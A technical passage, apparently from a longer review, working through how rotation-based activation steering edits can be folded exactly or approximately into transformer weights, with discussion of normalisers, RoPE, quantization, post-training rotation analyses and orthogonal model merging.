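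Let W_in be a reader that has absorbed its gains, W_out a writer, and F everything the model computes between them, including the exchange of information between tokens. After the edit, each attention or MLP part updates the steered stream s by

```
s  <-  s + W_out F(W_in N(s))
```

Now define t = R^T s. At the point of the edit, s = Rh, so t is simply the unedited stream h. Multiplying the update by R^T and substituting s = Rt gives

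```
t  <-  t + R^T W_out F(W_in R N(t))
```

This is an ordinary transformer update with different matrices. At the top of the stack, the scores for the next token are W_U N(s) = W_U R N(t), where W_U is the unembedding. The exact fold is therefore:

```
before the edit:    no change
later readers:      W_in   ->  W_in R
later writers:      W_out  ->  R^T W_out
unembedding:        W_U    ->  W_U R
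```

Any bias on a later writer also needs multiplying by R^T. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router takes its input from the stream, so it counts as a reader.

The folded model leaves h unrotated in its stream, and its later matrices produce the same outputs from h that the original matrices would produce from the rotated h.

A second exact fold changes the matrices before the edit and leaves the later ones unchanged. The embedding W_E becomes R W_E, earlier writers become R W_out, and earlier readers become W_in R^T. The stream is then rotated from the start, the earlier readers undo the rotation, and the stream equals Rh at the point of the edit. One can fold the edit into whichever side has fewer matrices. In a model with 32 blocks of seven matrices each, folding an edit after block 20 changes 85 matrices on the later side or 141 on the earlier side. Folding an edit after the last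 block into the later side changes only the unembedding.

For a rotation in one plane, the update to each matrix has rank at most 2, and all the updates share the same b and c. Stored as separate LoRA corrections, the updates would take up little space, even though the complete fold changes much of the model.

### Why one adjacent block is not enough

Suppose a two-dimensional stream is (1, 0), the edit rotates it 90 degrees to (0, 1), and the next block adds (1, 0). The steered stream is then (1, 1).

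If we change only the next block's readers, that block computes the right output, but the stream becomes (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), and all later blocks receive this instead of (1, 1). Changing the readers of every later block doesn't help, because they would receive R(2, 0) = (0, 2). This also rotates the block's own output, which the runtime edit does not rotate. If we also change the block's writer, the block adds R^T(1, 0) = (0, -1), the stream becomes (1, -1), and the next reader receives R(1, -1) = (1, 1), as it should.

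*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training algorithms, gives the same reason for sharing one rotation across a model: the skip term and the block's output must be in the same basis to be added. Neighbouring blocks could use different rotations only if the skip term were negligible next to the block's output.

The skip connection also makes repeated edits accumulate. If an operator rotates the stream by R_1 after one block and by R_2 after a later one, the matrices beyond both edits need the product R_2 R_1. Rotating the stream by 30 degrees in the same plane after each of twelve blocks turns anything present before the first edit by 360 degrees, back to where it started. The outputs of the blocks after the first edit turn by smaller amounts. The fold is still correct because the runtime edit has the same effect, but the total rotation can differ greatly from the angle applied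 at each layer.

### Computational invariance

The algebra behind the fold comes from research on compressing models. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the whole stream leaves the output of a transformer with RMSNorm unchanged, a property they call computational invariance. They follow the stream upward, as above, but start the rotation at the embedding and cancel it at the unembedding.

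SliceGPT uses this freedom to make models smaller. It chooses a rotation that moves the least-used directions of the stream into the last coordinates, and then deletes those coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. After 25% slicing, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its performance on tasks given without examples, and 99% after brief retraining. (The abstract gives the 99% figure without mentioning the retraining.)

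QuaRot and later compression methods also cancel their rotations, whereas a steering fold changes the matrices on only one side of the edit, so the rotation keeps its effect. The rotation can be folded into the matrices after the edit or into those before it. The two resulting models differ by one rotation of the entire model, so by the theorem they give the same output.

SliceGPT uses a different basis for each block because the important directions at different blocks do not line up. The skip connection between a block with basis Q_1 and one with basis Q_2 then needs an extra matrix, Q_1^T Q_2, which no neighbouring weight matrix can absorb. A runtime rotation of the stream is also a matrix on the skip connection. The steering fold works because its change of basis exactly cancels that matrix.

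Gong and colleagues tested the effect of sharing one rotation across all the matrices of a small, randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. The shared rotation left the model's predictions essentially unchanged, but giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them significantly.

### Nothing in between may fail to commute

**Learned gains.** RMSNorm without a learned gain commutes with every rotation. *KroQuant* (2026) checked this numerically with a random 64-dimensional rotation and found a largest deviation of 0.0000017, which is rounding error. A learned gain in front of the readers causes no problem if they can absorb it. In some diffusion models, however, the gain depends on a conditioning input and so changes at runtime. *SoloQ* (2026) points out that fixed weights then can't generally absorb the rotation.

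The order of gain and rotation matters. A rotation of the stream acts before the gain and gives the product WGR, while a rotation after the normaliser acts after the gain and gives WRG. The order also matters for OFT. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that moving the gains into the readers before training changes which models block-diagonal OFT can reach, unless the gains are constant within each block of coordinates.

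LayerNorm centres a vector by subtracting its mean, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction. A rotation can move useful information into that direction, and centring then removes it. For example, (1, -1) has mean zero, so centring leaves it unchanged. A 90-degree rotation turns it into (1, 1), which centring reduces to zero.

SliceGPT removes the centring step by multiplying the embedding and every writer by the centring matrix in advance. The stream then always has mean zero, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with gains and offsets that the readers can absorb. This conversion is not quite enough for steering, because a rotation can still push the stream into the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm deletes in the original model but RMSNorm keeps in the converted one. The two models behave the same if the rotation leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, which it does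 when b and c are both perpendicular to it. Directions computed from centred activations meet this requirement.

In practice, ignoring LayerNorm's centring step may do little harm. *KroQuant* reports a deviation of 0.92 for LayerNorm, but that is the largest of 2,048 entries in a 64-dimensional test. Centring removes only a vector's component along the all-ones direction, which holds about 1/d of a random d-dimensional vector's squared length. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that switching their small model to LayerNorm barely changed its invariance. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that even in Llama-3-8B, which has no centring step, hidden vectors are on average perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

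Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. It doesn't interfere with a rotation of the residual stream, because W_Q and W_K absorb that rotation before RoPE acts. But an edit T that acts on the queries after RoPE can't always be made permanent by storing T W_Q. If E_s is the position rotation for token s, the edited query is T E_s W_Q x, while storing T W_Q gives E_s T W_Q x. These match at every position only if T commutes with every E_s.

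In *WUSH-KV*, Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues (2026) worked out which matrices T commute with RoPE's rotations. If every coordinate pair has a different frequency, T can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. It cannot reflect within a pair, because reflecting after a turn by θ is the same as reflecting first and then turning by -θ. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses the permitted 2 by 2 rotations and merges them into the query and key weights.

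Some models also normalise the queries and keys before RoPE, with learned gains. T must then commute with those gains as well. Chen and colleagues show that, for generic gains, T can only leave each pair unchanged or flip the sign of both its coordinates.

Rotating both queries and keys by the same matrix M has very different effects before and after RoPE:

```
after RoPE:    (M E_i q)^T (M E_j k)  =  q^T E_i^T E_j k
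before RoPE:   (E_i M q)^T (E_j M k)  =  q^T M^T E_i^T E_j M k
```

Applying the same rotation M to queries and keys after RoPE has no effect, because M cancels in the attention scores. Applying it before RoPE generally changes the scores in a way that depends on the distance between the tokens, as *MeRoTune* (2026) points out for a model-merging method. This is a problem for methods that need the rotations to cancel, but it allows a steering edit to have an effect. The edit can be folded into the weights by storing M W_Q and M W_K, provided no normaliser comes between the projection and the edit.

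Values have no position encoding, and attention only sums them with scalar weights. Rotating one head's output is therefore the same as rotating each value before the sum, and the rotation can be merged exactly into the matching columns of W_O.

**Gains on block outputs.** If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains in the normaliser that Gemma 2 adds after each attention and MLP part, the update is

```
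h  <-  h + Γ N(W_out z)
```

where z is the input of the writer. The fold needs this output multiplied by R^T. Storing R^T W_out gives Γ R^T N(W_out z), while the correct result is R^T Γ N(W_out z). Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, the normalised output is (1, 0), and R^T is a 90-degree turn. The correct result is (0, 2), but the stored matrix gives (0, 1). The writer cannot absorb Γ, because the normaliser stands between them.

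The two results agree only if the rotation does not mix coordinates that have different gains. One could replace Γ with R^T Γ, but *Astro* (2026) notes that a dense rotation turns the normaliser's elementwise scaling into a full matrix multiplication. A rotation in one plane adds little computation, but the model then needs special code, which folding was meant to avoid.

Models other than Gemma 2 also normalise block outputs. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), OLMo 2 normalises block outputs instead of block inputs. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that normalises both. Within each of its output normalisers, all gains start at the same value, so a rotation initially commutes with the normaliser, but training can make the gains unequal.

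A rotation directly after an input normaliser still folds exactly in Gemma 2, because it never reaches the output gains. An edit of the stream after the last block also folds exactly, because it changes only the unembedding. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows that Gemma 2 represents each gain as 1 + γ, so after a reader has absorbed a gain, the stored γ has to be 0 instead of 1.

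Some models tie their embeddings, using one matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Rotating the whole model keeps the two equal if the final gains are all 1, since both rotate the same way. A steering fold changes only one of them, so the model needs a separate copy. The extra memory can be noticeable in small models. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), giving a tied Phi model a separate 4-bit output matrix increased its loaded weights from 7.17 to 7.47 GiB. A 16-bit copy would add almost four times as much.

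### Comparing the edits

The table assumes a pre-norm model with RMSNorm and no output gains.

| Edit at one layer | Linear | Fold after a normaliser | Fold in the stream | Invertible | Preserves length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-offset rotation | Yes | Next readers | All later matrices, or all earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection | Yes | Next readers | All later matrices, or all earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
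| Vector addition | No, but a fixed bias | Bias on the next readers | Bias on the writer just before it | Yes | No |
| Direction removal | Yes | Next readers | None for a single layer | No | No |
| Target-angle rotation | No | None | None | No | Yes |

Vector addition is by far the easiest residual-stream intervention to fold into the weights. The stream is a sum, so adding a vector to it is the same as adding that vector to the last output written to it, and the skip connection carries the vector onward. The only complication is that many current models have no biases, so the file format has to allow one.

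Direction removal has a simpler formula than rotation but is harder to fold into the weights at a single layer. The rotation fold uses R^T to undo the edit where it should not apply, but removal has no inverse. Earlier layers may need the component along d, and later layers may write a new component along d that the edit should not remove. Multiplying the embedding and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by I - d d^T avoids this conflict, because the stream then never contains any component along d.

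### Approximate folding

When an edit has no exact fold, one can look for a fixed edit that comes close. The obvious replacement for a target-angle rotation is a rotation by the average offset. If an activation has length r inside the plane and needs a turn of f, but receives the average turn f0, it misses its target by

```
error = 2 r sin(|f - f0| / 2)
```

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle. For r = 3 and a gap of 20 degrees, it is about 1.04. For the activations (4, 3, 12) and (-3, 4, 12), which both have r = 5, and a target of 90 degrees, rotating by the average offset leaves each activation 45 degrees from the target. The resulting error is 3.83, which is large relative to r.

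An ordinary average of angles can also go badly wrong. Offsets of 170 and -170 degrees average to zero, although both are nearly half-turns. The angle that minimises the mean squared error is the direction of the vector

```
sum over activations i of  r_i² (cos f_i, sin f_i)
```

which is 180 degrees in this example when the two lengths are equal. If the offsets spread evenly around the circle, the vector is close to zero and no fixed rotation works well.

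A different approximation often suits target-angle rotation better. The formula h - Ph + |Ph| u fails to be linear plus a bias only because |Ph| varies. Replacing |Ph| by its average r0 gives

```
h - Ph + r0 u,     error = | |Ph| - r0 |
```

The approximation's error depends on how much the lengths inside the plane vary, not on the angles. The error is zero for the two example activations, which both have length 5 in the plane. After a normaliser, this edit can be folded exactly into the readers by replacing W with W(I - P) and adding the bias r0 W u. The approximation is no longer a rotation, because it removes the plane component and adds a fixed vector. The target-angle edit already discards an activation's original angle in the plane, and the approximation also discards its length there. To know which replacement is better, one would have to measure the spread of |Ph| in each layer.

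Least-squares fitting extends this to edits without a convenient formula. One records activations as the columns of a matrix X and the steered versions as the columns of Y, and then looks for the orthogonal R that minimises the total squared error. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed solution:

```
minimise ‖R X - Y‖²:     Y X^T = U S V^T,     R = U V^T
```

The second equation is a singular value decomposition. *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) uses the same solution to find rotations that make activations easier to round. The best orthogonal matrix may include a reflection. If it does and a true rotation is needed, flipping the sign of the column of U for the smallest singular value removes the reflection. Fitting an unrestricted matrix instead gives a smaller error on the recorded activations, but a matrix that is not orthogonal does not commute with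 RMSNorm, so it can be folded into the weights exactly only if it is applied after a normaliser.

A small error in the activations doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of an activation error e on the model's predictions by

```
KL divergence ≈ ½ e^T H e
```

where the KL divergence measures how far the predicted distribution moves and H contains its second derivatives. In Llama-3.2-3B, they held the size of the error fixed and varied only its direction. Directions that H marked as sensitive generally changed the predictions more. Taking sensitivity into account also improved their pruning method. At 30% pruning of the same model, the KL divergence was 0.94, compared with 1.58 for SliceGPT. A fit of steered activations could use H in the same way, to put the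 unavoidable error where it does least harm.

The most flexible option is to train on the steered model's outputs. One runs the model with steering switched on, records its next-token probabilities, and fine-tunes an unsteered copy to match them:

```
minimise the average of  KL( p_steered(next token) ‖ p_tuned(next token) )
```

A transformer is nonlinear as a whole, so a tuned model can imitate gates and target angles that no single matrix could reproduce. However, it isn't guaranteed to match the runtime edit on prompts outside the training set. For a gated edit, the training set needs plenty of prompts on which the gate stays closed, or the tuned model may learn to apply the new behaviour everywhere.

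### Rounding and quantization

The exact folds above all require exact arithmetic, a condition that Ashkboos and colleagues also state for QuaRot's rotations. *SoloQ* states that the equivalence generally fails with 4-bit weights and activations, and describes folding as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Later work on quantization shows how much the choice of rotation can matter. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns its rotations by training on the model's loss. *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses rotations that spread activation values more evenly, which takes much less computation. Thrash and colleagues compared these methods with QuaRot and their own method, using 4-bit weights and activations. They averaged perplexity over three text collections and accuracy over nine tests.

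| Method | Llama-3-8B perplexity | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-70B perplexity | Llama-3-70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 8.92 | 66.0 | 6.19 | 72.7 |
| QuaRot | 11.06 | 61.1 | 13.26 | 57.5 |
| SpinQuant | 11.13 | 61.8 | 9.31 | 65.4 |
| DartQuant | 10.79 | 62.0 | 8.31 | 68.2 |
| ConQuR | 10.62 | 62.5 | 8.29 | 67.6 |

None of these rotations would change the model's output in exact arithmetic. The accuracy spread of more than ten points on the 70B model therefore comes from how much rounding degrades each rotated model.

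These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Qiu and colleagues that rotation preserves the range of individual weights, which the neuron with weights (1, 1) already contradicted. A 45-degree rotation changes those weights to (1.41, 0). If weights are rounded to 15 evenly spaced levels between plus and minus the largest weight, this rotation increases the spacing from 0.14 to 0.20, and the worst rounding error grows in proportion. Rotating (1.41, 0) back by 45 degrees shrinks the range again, and compression methods rely on this effect. *OptRot* (2025) selects rotations specifically to reduce unusually large weights. In the same paragraph as their claim, Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that rotations even out the sizes of weights, which would be impossible if the range stayed fixed.

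A weaker version of the claim is true. In OFT with blocks of 32 coordinates, the part of a neuron inside each block keeps its length, so the largest entry there can change by a factor of at most √32, about 5.7, while LoRA has no such limit. But Qiu and colleagues also state that LoRA's worst-case rounding error is always larger, by the size of the largest entry in its correction. That statement compares only upper bounds, and a LoRA correction can also make the range smaller, as when -0.5 is added to a weight of 1.

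A steering rotation in a single plane has the opposite problem, because it changes each weight so little that rounding can erase the change. If b and c are spread over many coordinates, even a 90-degree turn changes a typical weight by only about 3% of its size in a neuron with 4,096 inputs and no special relation to the plane. If the largest weight is three times the typical one, the 15 levels are 0.43 typical weights apart, so a weight has to move by more than 0.21 typical weights to reach the next level. Rounding the merged weights back to the old levels would therefore return nearly all of them to their old values and remove most of the steering effect. Neurons that respond strongly to the plane change more, so their edits are more likely to survive rounding.

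It is therefore better to fold the rotation into the full-precision weights and quantize afterwards. Those weights do not start on the grid, so some lie near a rounding boundary, where even a small change moves them to a different level. One can also apply a QuaRot-style rotation to the whole folded model before rounding, since the theorem behind it holds for any weights. If only a 4-bit model is available, keeping the rotation as a separate runtime step avoids rounding the weights a second time.

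## How far ordinary post-training already acts as a rotation

OFT lets the weights change only by rotation. If ordinary fine-tuning also mostly rotated the weights, OFT's constraint would rule out little and could hardly explain any advantage OFT has. He and Cao (2026) argue in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* that ordinary training does come close to a rotation. They compared each weight matrix in released models with the corresponding matrix in their base models.

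### Base models and their descendants

The main comparison uses models with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the base model, trained only to predict text. Its instruction-tuned version was trained on instructions paired with good answers. The reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on long worked solutions by a larger model. As a control, He and Cao used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with the same architecture but different pretraining data.

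They compared the singular value decompositions, W = U S V^T. The columns of V (the right singular vectors) are input directions, and those of U (the left singular vectors) are the matching output directions. (He and Cao write the layer as xW, which swaps left and right.)

Training barely changed the shape of the singular value spectrum. The table gives the average ratio of a trained model's singular values to its base model's, for the largest 90% of singular values.

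| Base model | Instruction-tuned, W_Q | Instruction-tuned, W_O | Reasoning, W_Q | Reasoning, W_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.907 | 0.904 | 0.971 | 1.355 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.984 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.004 | 1.411 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.395 |

The standard deviation of each ratio was below 0.02. For W_Q in the control, the ratio averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Ordinary training therefore nearly preserved the spectrum, up to one overall factor. In the two larger base models, instruction tuning also kept that factor close to 1. The 10% shrinkage in the Qwen2.5-Math models needs another explanation. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same factor at each training step, would produce this pattern, but nobody has shown it is the cause.

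The attention output matrix W_O is the exception. Its singular values grew by 36% to 41% in the reasoning models, and He and Cao treat this as a mark of reasoning training. But DeepSeek made all four reasoning models, so the growth could equally be a mark of DeepSeek's training procedure. Measuring a reasoning model that another developer trained from one of the same base models would help separate these explanations.

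He and Cao interpret the common factor as a change in temperature, which controls how evenly attention spreads over the tokens. If W_Q and W_K both shrink to 0.9 of their original size, the attention scores shrink to 0.81 of theirs, which is equivalent to raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 1.23. Their formula leaves out the normaliser's gains, although they found that training rescales those too, and an 11% increase in the gains would cancel the shrinkage in the scores.

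For the singular vectors, they computed two matrices:

```
Q_L = U_base^T U_post        Q_R = V_base^T V_post
```

Q_L describes how the left singular vectors moved, and Q_R does the same for the right ones. In the trained models the two were nearly equal, so Q_L^T Q_R was close to the identity, while Q_L itself was not. In the control the match was much weaker. The pattern also appeared in models trained by reinforcement learning, and in Mistral and Gemma models. (The score divides the distance from the identity by the matrix size n, so even unrelated orthogonal matrices of size 4,096 score only about 0.02. Only comparisons between scores are meaningful.)

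He and Cao summarise post-training as one scaling factor α and one shared orthogonal matrix Q:

```
W_post ≈ α · U_base Q S_base Q^T V_base^T
```

This formula turns the left and right singular vectors together, whereas OFT's input-side rotation turns only the right ones.

### Changing the scaling or the rotation alone

To test the scaling, He and Cao kept each trained model's singular vectors but replaced its singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded factor such as 0.9 or 1.4. The instruction-tuned 1.5B model's score went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and from 65.5% to 61.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning model's score rose from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K and from 32.7% to 41.5% on MATH-500. Part of that gain may come from the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The altered model's GSM8K answers averaged 427 tokens instead of 540, so fewer of them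 may have reached the limit.

Using singular values from the control model reduced every score to zero. This shows that a model does not work with every spectrum, but the control's singular values were also about a third smaller overall. Rescaling them to the right average size first would have tested the effect of their shape alone.

The test of the rotation changed all the attention matrices. For a square matrix, the versions are

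```
trained:    U_base Q_L S_post Q_R^T V_base^T
ablated:    U_base     S_post Q_R^T V_base^T
restored:   U_base Q_R S_post Q_R^T V_base^T
```

The ablated models produced nonsense and scored zero on every test. Restoring the missing rotation, using Q_R in place of Q_L, brought the instruction-tuned 1.5B model back to 84.5% on GSM8K and 66.2% on MATH-500. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it reached only 41.3%, compared with 48.0% before the change. The same repair was less reliable in the MLP matrices. One version left the 1.5B model at 61.5% on GSM8K, and the 14B reasoning model collapsed.

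He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation carries the core of what a model learns in post-training. A simpler reading is that the rotation is mostly a by-product of the update being small.

### What a small random update would do

Any two complete sets of perpendicular unit vectors in the same space are related by some orthogonal matrix. Q_L and Q_R would therefore be orthogonal after any training of a square matrix, however destructive, so only their near-equality is informative. The calculation below is theoretical, but it suggests that a small update with no special structure would produce much of that near-equality.

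Take a square matrix with distinct, positive singular values s_1, s_2 and so on, and write a small update dW in the base model's own directions as E = U^T dW V. To first order, Q_L is I + L and Q_R is I + K, where L and K are skew-symmetric. Comparing the old and new decompositions gives two equations for each pair of directions i and j:

```
E_ij = s_j L_ij - s_i K_ij
E_ji = s_j K_ij - s_i L_ij
```

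Their solutions are the rotation rates on the left and on the right:

```
L_ij = (s_j E_ij + s_i E_ji) / (s_j² - s_i²)
K_ij = (s_i E_ij + s_j E_ji) / (s_j² - s_i²)
```

Adding and subtracting them separates what the two sides share from how they differ:

```
L_ij + K_ij = (E_ij + E_ji) / (s_j - s_i)
L_ij - K_ij = (E_ij - E_ji) / (s_j + s_i)
```

The formula for the shared rotation has the gap between two singular values in its denominator, while the formula for the difference has their sum. When the two values are close, the shared rotation can therefore be large while the difference stays tiny.

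Suppose s_i = 1.00, s_j = 1.01, E_ij = 0.002 and E_ji = 0.001. The left singular vectors turn by 0.1502 radians and the right ones by 0.1498, about 8.6 degrees each. If s_j is 3 instead, the rates are 0.0009 and 0.0006. They now differ by 40%, but both are so small that the two matrices still look alike. (The formulas for L and K fail when the gap is smaller than the update. The shared rotation can then be of any size, but the difference between the sides remains small.)

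This account fits several details that He and Cao report. Large entries of Q_L and Q_R lie near the diagonal, where they link vectors with similar singular values, because the values are sorted by size. The largest singular values tend to be well separated, and their vectors hardly rotate. When He and Cao fine-tuned the 1.5B base model, the pattern was already there after the first pass through the data, when the update should be smallest. They remark in an appendix that post-training looks like a perturbation of the pretrained directions.

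The large shared rotation may also change the matrix very little. In the example, rotating both sides by 8.6 degrees changes no entry by more than 0.0015, because it mixes two directions that the matrix stretches almost equally. Rotating only one side changes entries by about 0.15, a hundred times as much. The ablation therefore makes a far larger change than training did, and this alone could explain the collapse.

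The arbitrary signs of singular vectors may add to the damage. Multiplying both a left singular vector and its right partner by -1 leaves a singular value decomposition valid, so separate decompositions of the base and trained models can give matching vectors different signs. The ablation formula pairs left vectors from one model with right vectors from the other without matching their signs. Where the signs differ, the ablated matrix reverses that part of its output, but in the restored version the signs cancel.

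A control with random updates would settle the question. It would add to each base matrix a random matrix of the same size as the real update, then compute Q_L and Q_R and repeat the ablation and the repair. A stricter version would also give the random matrix the real update's singular values, since training may concentrate its changes in a few directions. If the scores were the same, the near-equality of Q_L and Q_R would be evidence of little about post-training except that its changes are small. If the real updates matched better than the random ones, training would be producing more symmetric changes, those with E_ij close to E_ji. He and Cao used another pretrained model as their control, which differs from the base far more than a fine-tuned model does.

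To explain equal rotations theoretically, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *CORA* that among all matrices with given new singular values, the one closest to the original rotates both sides equally. This is true, but when the singular values are distinct, the closest matrix keeps the old singular vectors and changes only the singular values, so both rotations are zero.

Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning method builds in the equality by rotating both sides of small groups of rows together. On HumanEval, a programming test, removing the right-hand rotation lowered Mistral-7B's score by 2.4 to 9.8 points. But when they also removed a learned scaling of the singular values, the one-sided version matched the full method's 40.9% at one of the five sizes. Two-sided rotation may be a useful design, but these results do not show that ordinary training rotates both sides in this way.

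### Angles and lengths of activations

An earlier argument for rotation came from activations, in Liao and Monz's pilot study for RoAd. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of sentences, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They compared the vector that summarises each sentence near the top of the network before and after training, and found that its direction changed more than its length.

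Almost any small change to a high-dimensional vector affects its direction much more than its length. In hundreds of dimensions, a random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the vector it displaces. If the displacement is a tenth as long as the vector, it turns the vector by about 5.7 degrees but lengthens it by only about 0.5%. The result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning is biased toward rotation.

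In a second experiment, Liao and Monz froze the model and trained a small classifier on its output for four language-understanding tasks. One version of the classifier's first layer received only the angles between the activation and the layer's neurons, and another received only the lengths. Angles worked far better, and lengths alone did worse than an untrained model with random weights. The comparison was uneven, though, because an activation has hundreds of angles to the neurons but only one length.

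Using both magnitudes and angles worked better than using angles alone on three of the tasks (recognising paraphrases, rating sentence similarity and judging grammar), so the tested versions of RoAd also learn scaling factors.

### Merging models by averaging rotations

Model merging gives a more practical test. Developers often fine-tune one base model separately for mathematics, coding and other tasks, and merging combines these "experts" into a single model without further training. Additive methods combine the differences between each expert's weights and the base model's, W_i - W_0. Task arithmetic adds these differences up with a scaling factor, and TIES first removes small or conflicting changes.

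Yang, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Orthogonal Model Merging*, average rotations instead. Their method, OrthoMerge, is simplest for experts trained with OFT, each of which already has an orthogonal matrix R_i. The plain average of several rotations is usually not a rotation, so they convert each R_i back to the skew-symmetric matrix behind it, average those, and return through the Cayley transform:

```
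Q_i = (R_i - I)(R_i + I)^-1
Q   = c · (Q_1 + ... + Q_N) / N
```

The factor c makes the size of Q equal to the average size of the Q_i. Without it, expert rotations in unrelated directions partly cancel each other, and the merged model moves back toward the base model.

Yang and colleagues merged five OFT experts based on Llama-3.1-8B, for mathematics, coding, science, commonsense and social knowledge. OrthoMerge averaged 46.25% on the five matching tests, compared with 44.97% for the best additive merge of the same experts. Averaging the R_i directly gave 39.53%. Averaging the Q_i instead keeps the result orthogonal and raised the score by about 1.5 points, to 41.01%. Including c restores the size of the merged rotation and accounted for most of the gain, adding about 5.2 points to reach 46.25%.

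For experts trained in other ways, OrthoMerge first splits each one into a rotation and a remainder:

```
W_i = W_0 R_i + ρ_i
```

R_i is the orthogonal matrix that brings W_0 R_i closest to W_i, found by solving the Procrustes problem from the previous section. OrthoMerge averages the rotations as before, merges the remainders additively and adds the two results. A "global" version fits R_i to the whole update. A "conflict-aware" version fits R_i only to the neuron changes that point against the average change across experts, and leaves everything else in the remainder.

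The global version extracts a rotation whose size grows with that of the full update. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a substantial part of the update is rotational, but they do not compare the rotational share with that of a random update, which would also be substantial. A d by d matrix can change in d² independent directions, and small input-side rotations account for d(d - 1)/2 of them, so about half of the squared size of a small random update is rotational. For matrices with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B's MLP, the share is about 14% for W_gate and 86% for W_down. Only a share well above these levels would suggest that training produces more rotation than chance would.

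Treating more of the update as rotation does not give better scores. This table shows average scores across five kinds of task for experts fully fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. TSV-M is an additive method that uses singular value decompositions.

| Method for the remainder | Additive merge alone | With conflict-aware rotation | With global rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 34.16 | 34.31 | 35.48 |
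| TIES | 39.16 | 41.57 | 39.34 |
| TSV-M | 41.52 | 42.07 | 40.03 |

The conflict-aware version gave the best result, 42.07, and Yang and colleagues found that its rotational part was very small. The global version improved the weakest additive method but worsened the strongest.

### The objection about singular values

Sui, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that a single orthogonal matrix cannot change singular values, so OrthoMerge has to leave any change to them in the remainder. Their method, CORAM, cuts each weight matrix into slices of 8 or 16 rows and decomposes each slice separately. It then averages the rotations of the left singular vectors, the relative changes in the singular values, and the right singular vectors, using a mean suited to each.

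Averaging shrinks the update here too, so CORAM multiplies the merged change by κ√N, where N is the number of experts. A rule sets κ to 1.15 if the experts' updates are similar in size and to 0.5 if they are very uneven. For five experts with similar updates, this multiplies the change by about 2.6 along a straight line in weight space, so the final result is no longer a rotation.

Sui and colleagues reran the rival methods using the same test procedure. The table shows each method's average scores on the experts' own tasks, using the best version of the method for each set of experts.

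| Experts | Best additive merge | OrthoMerge | CORAM, κ from the rule | CORAM, best strength tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five OFT-trained, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.23 | 57.13 | 57.98 | 58.21 |
| Five fully fine-tuned, Llama-3.2-3B | 43.45 | 42.13 | 43.48 | 43.48 |
| Three vision-language, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.70 | 63.56 | 64.38 | 64.38 |
| Five fully fine-tuned, Gemma-2-9B | 54.57 | 54.74 | 54.71 | 54.99 |

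OrthoMerge beat the best additive method on two sets of experts and lost on the other two. Its lead over task arithmetic on the OFT experts was 0.9 points in the rerun, compared with 4.8 in the original paper. The two papers used different test procedures, which had a large effect on the science questions, where task arithmetic on these experts scored 22.62% in the original paper and 86.29% in the rerun. The original paper also reports only 6.12% for unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on these questions, which is so low for a multiple-choice test that the model may have been answering in a format the grader did not recognise.

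On Gemma, CORAM beats OrthoMerge only if one uses the test scores to choose the strength. When the rule sets the strength, CORAM scores 0.03 points lower, even though Sui and colleagues had calibrated κ = 0.5 on that model.

The first row also casts doubt on their explanation for the gains. OFT rotates the input side, which leaves the singular values of the whole matrix and of every slice unchanged, so these experts have no changes in singular values for CORAM to capture. Yet the plain version of CORAM, which doesn't mask conflicting changes, scored 57.72 on them, 0.59 points above OrthoMerge. That gain must come from something else, such as the slicing or the strength of the merged update.

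CORAM also kept slightly less of the base models' general ability than OrthoMerge did. On tests outside the experts' fields, its best reported averages were 0.2 to 1.2 points lower for all four sets of experts.

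## Does orthogonality explain why capabilities are preserved?

An orthogonal update in fine-tuning preserves the singular values of a weight matrix, the lengths of its neurons and the angles between them, while in steering it preserves the length of an activation. The usual argument for orthogonal methods is that these quantities encode the abilities the model acquired in pretraining, so preserving them preserves those abilities.

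The first premise is a theorem if the rotation is exact and, for the neurons, acts on the input side. The second premise is a claim about how trained networks work, and a thought experiment shows that it is false as stated.

### A rotation that would ruin a layer

Suppose we replace a weight matrix W, which has 4,096 inputs, with WR, where R is a rotation drawn at random from all rotations of the input space. This preserves every singular value, the length of every neuron, every angle between neurons and the hyperspherical energy.

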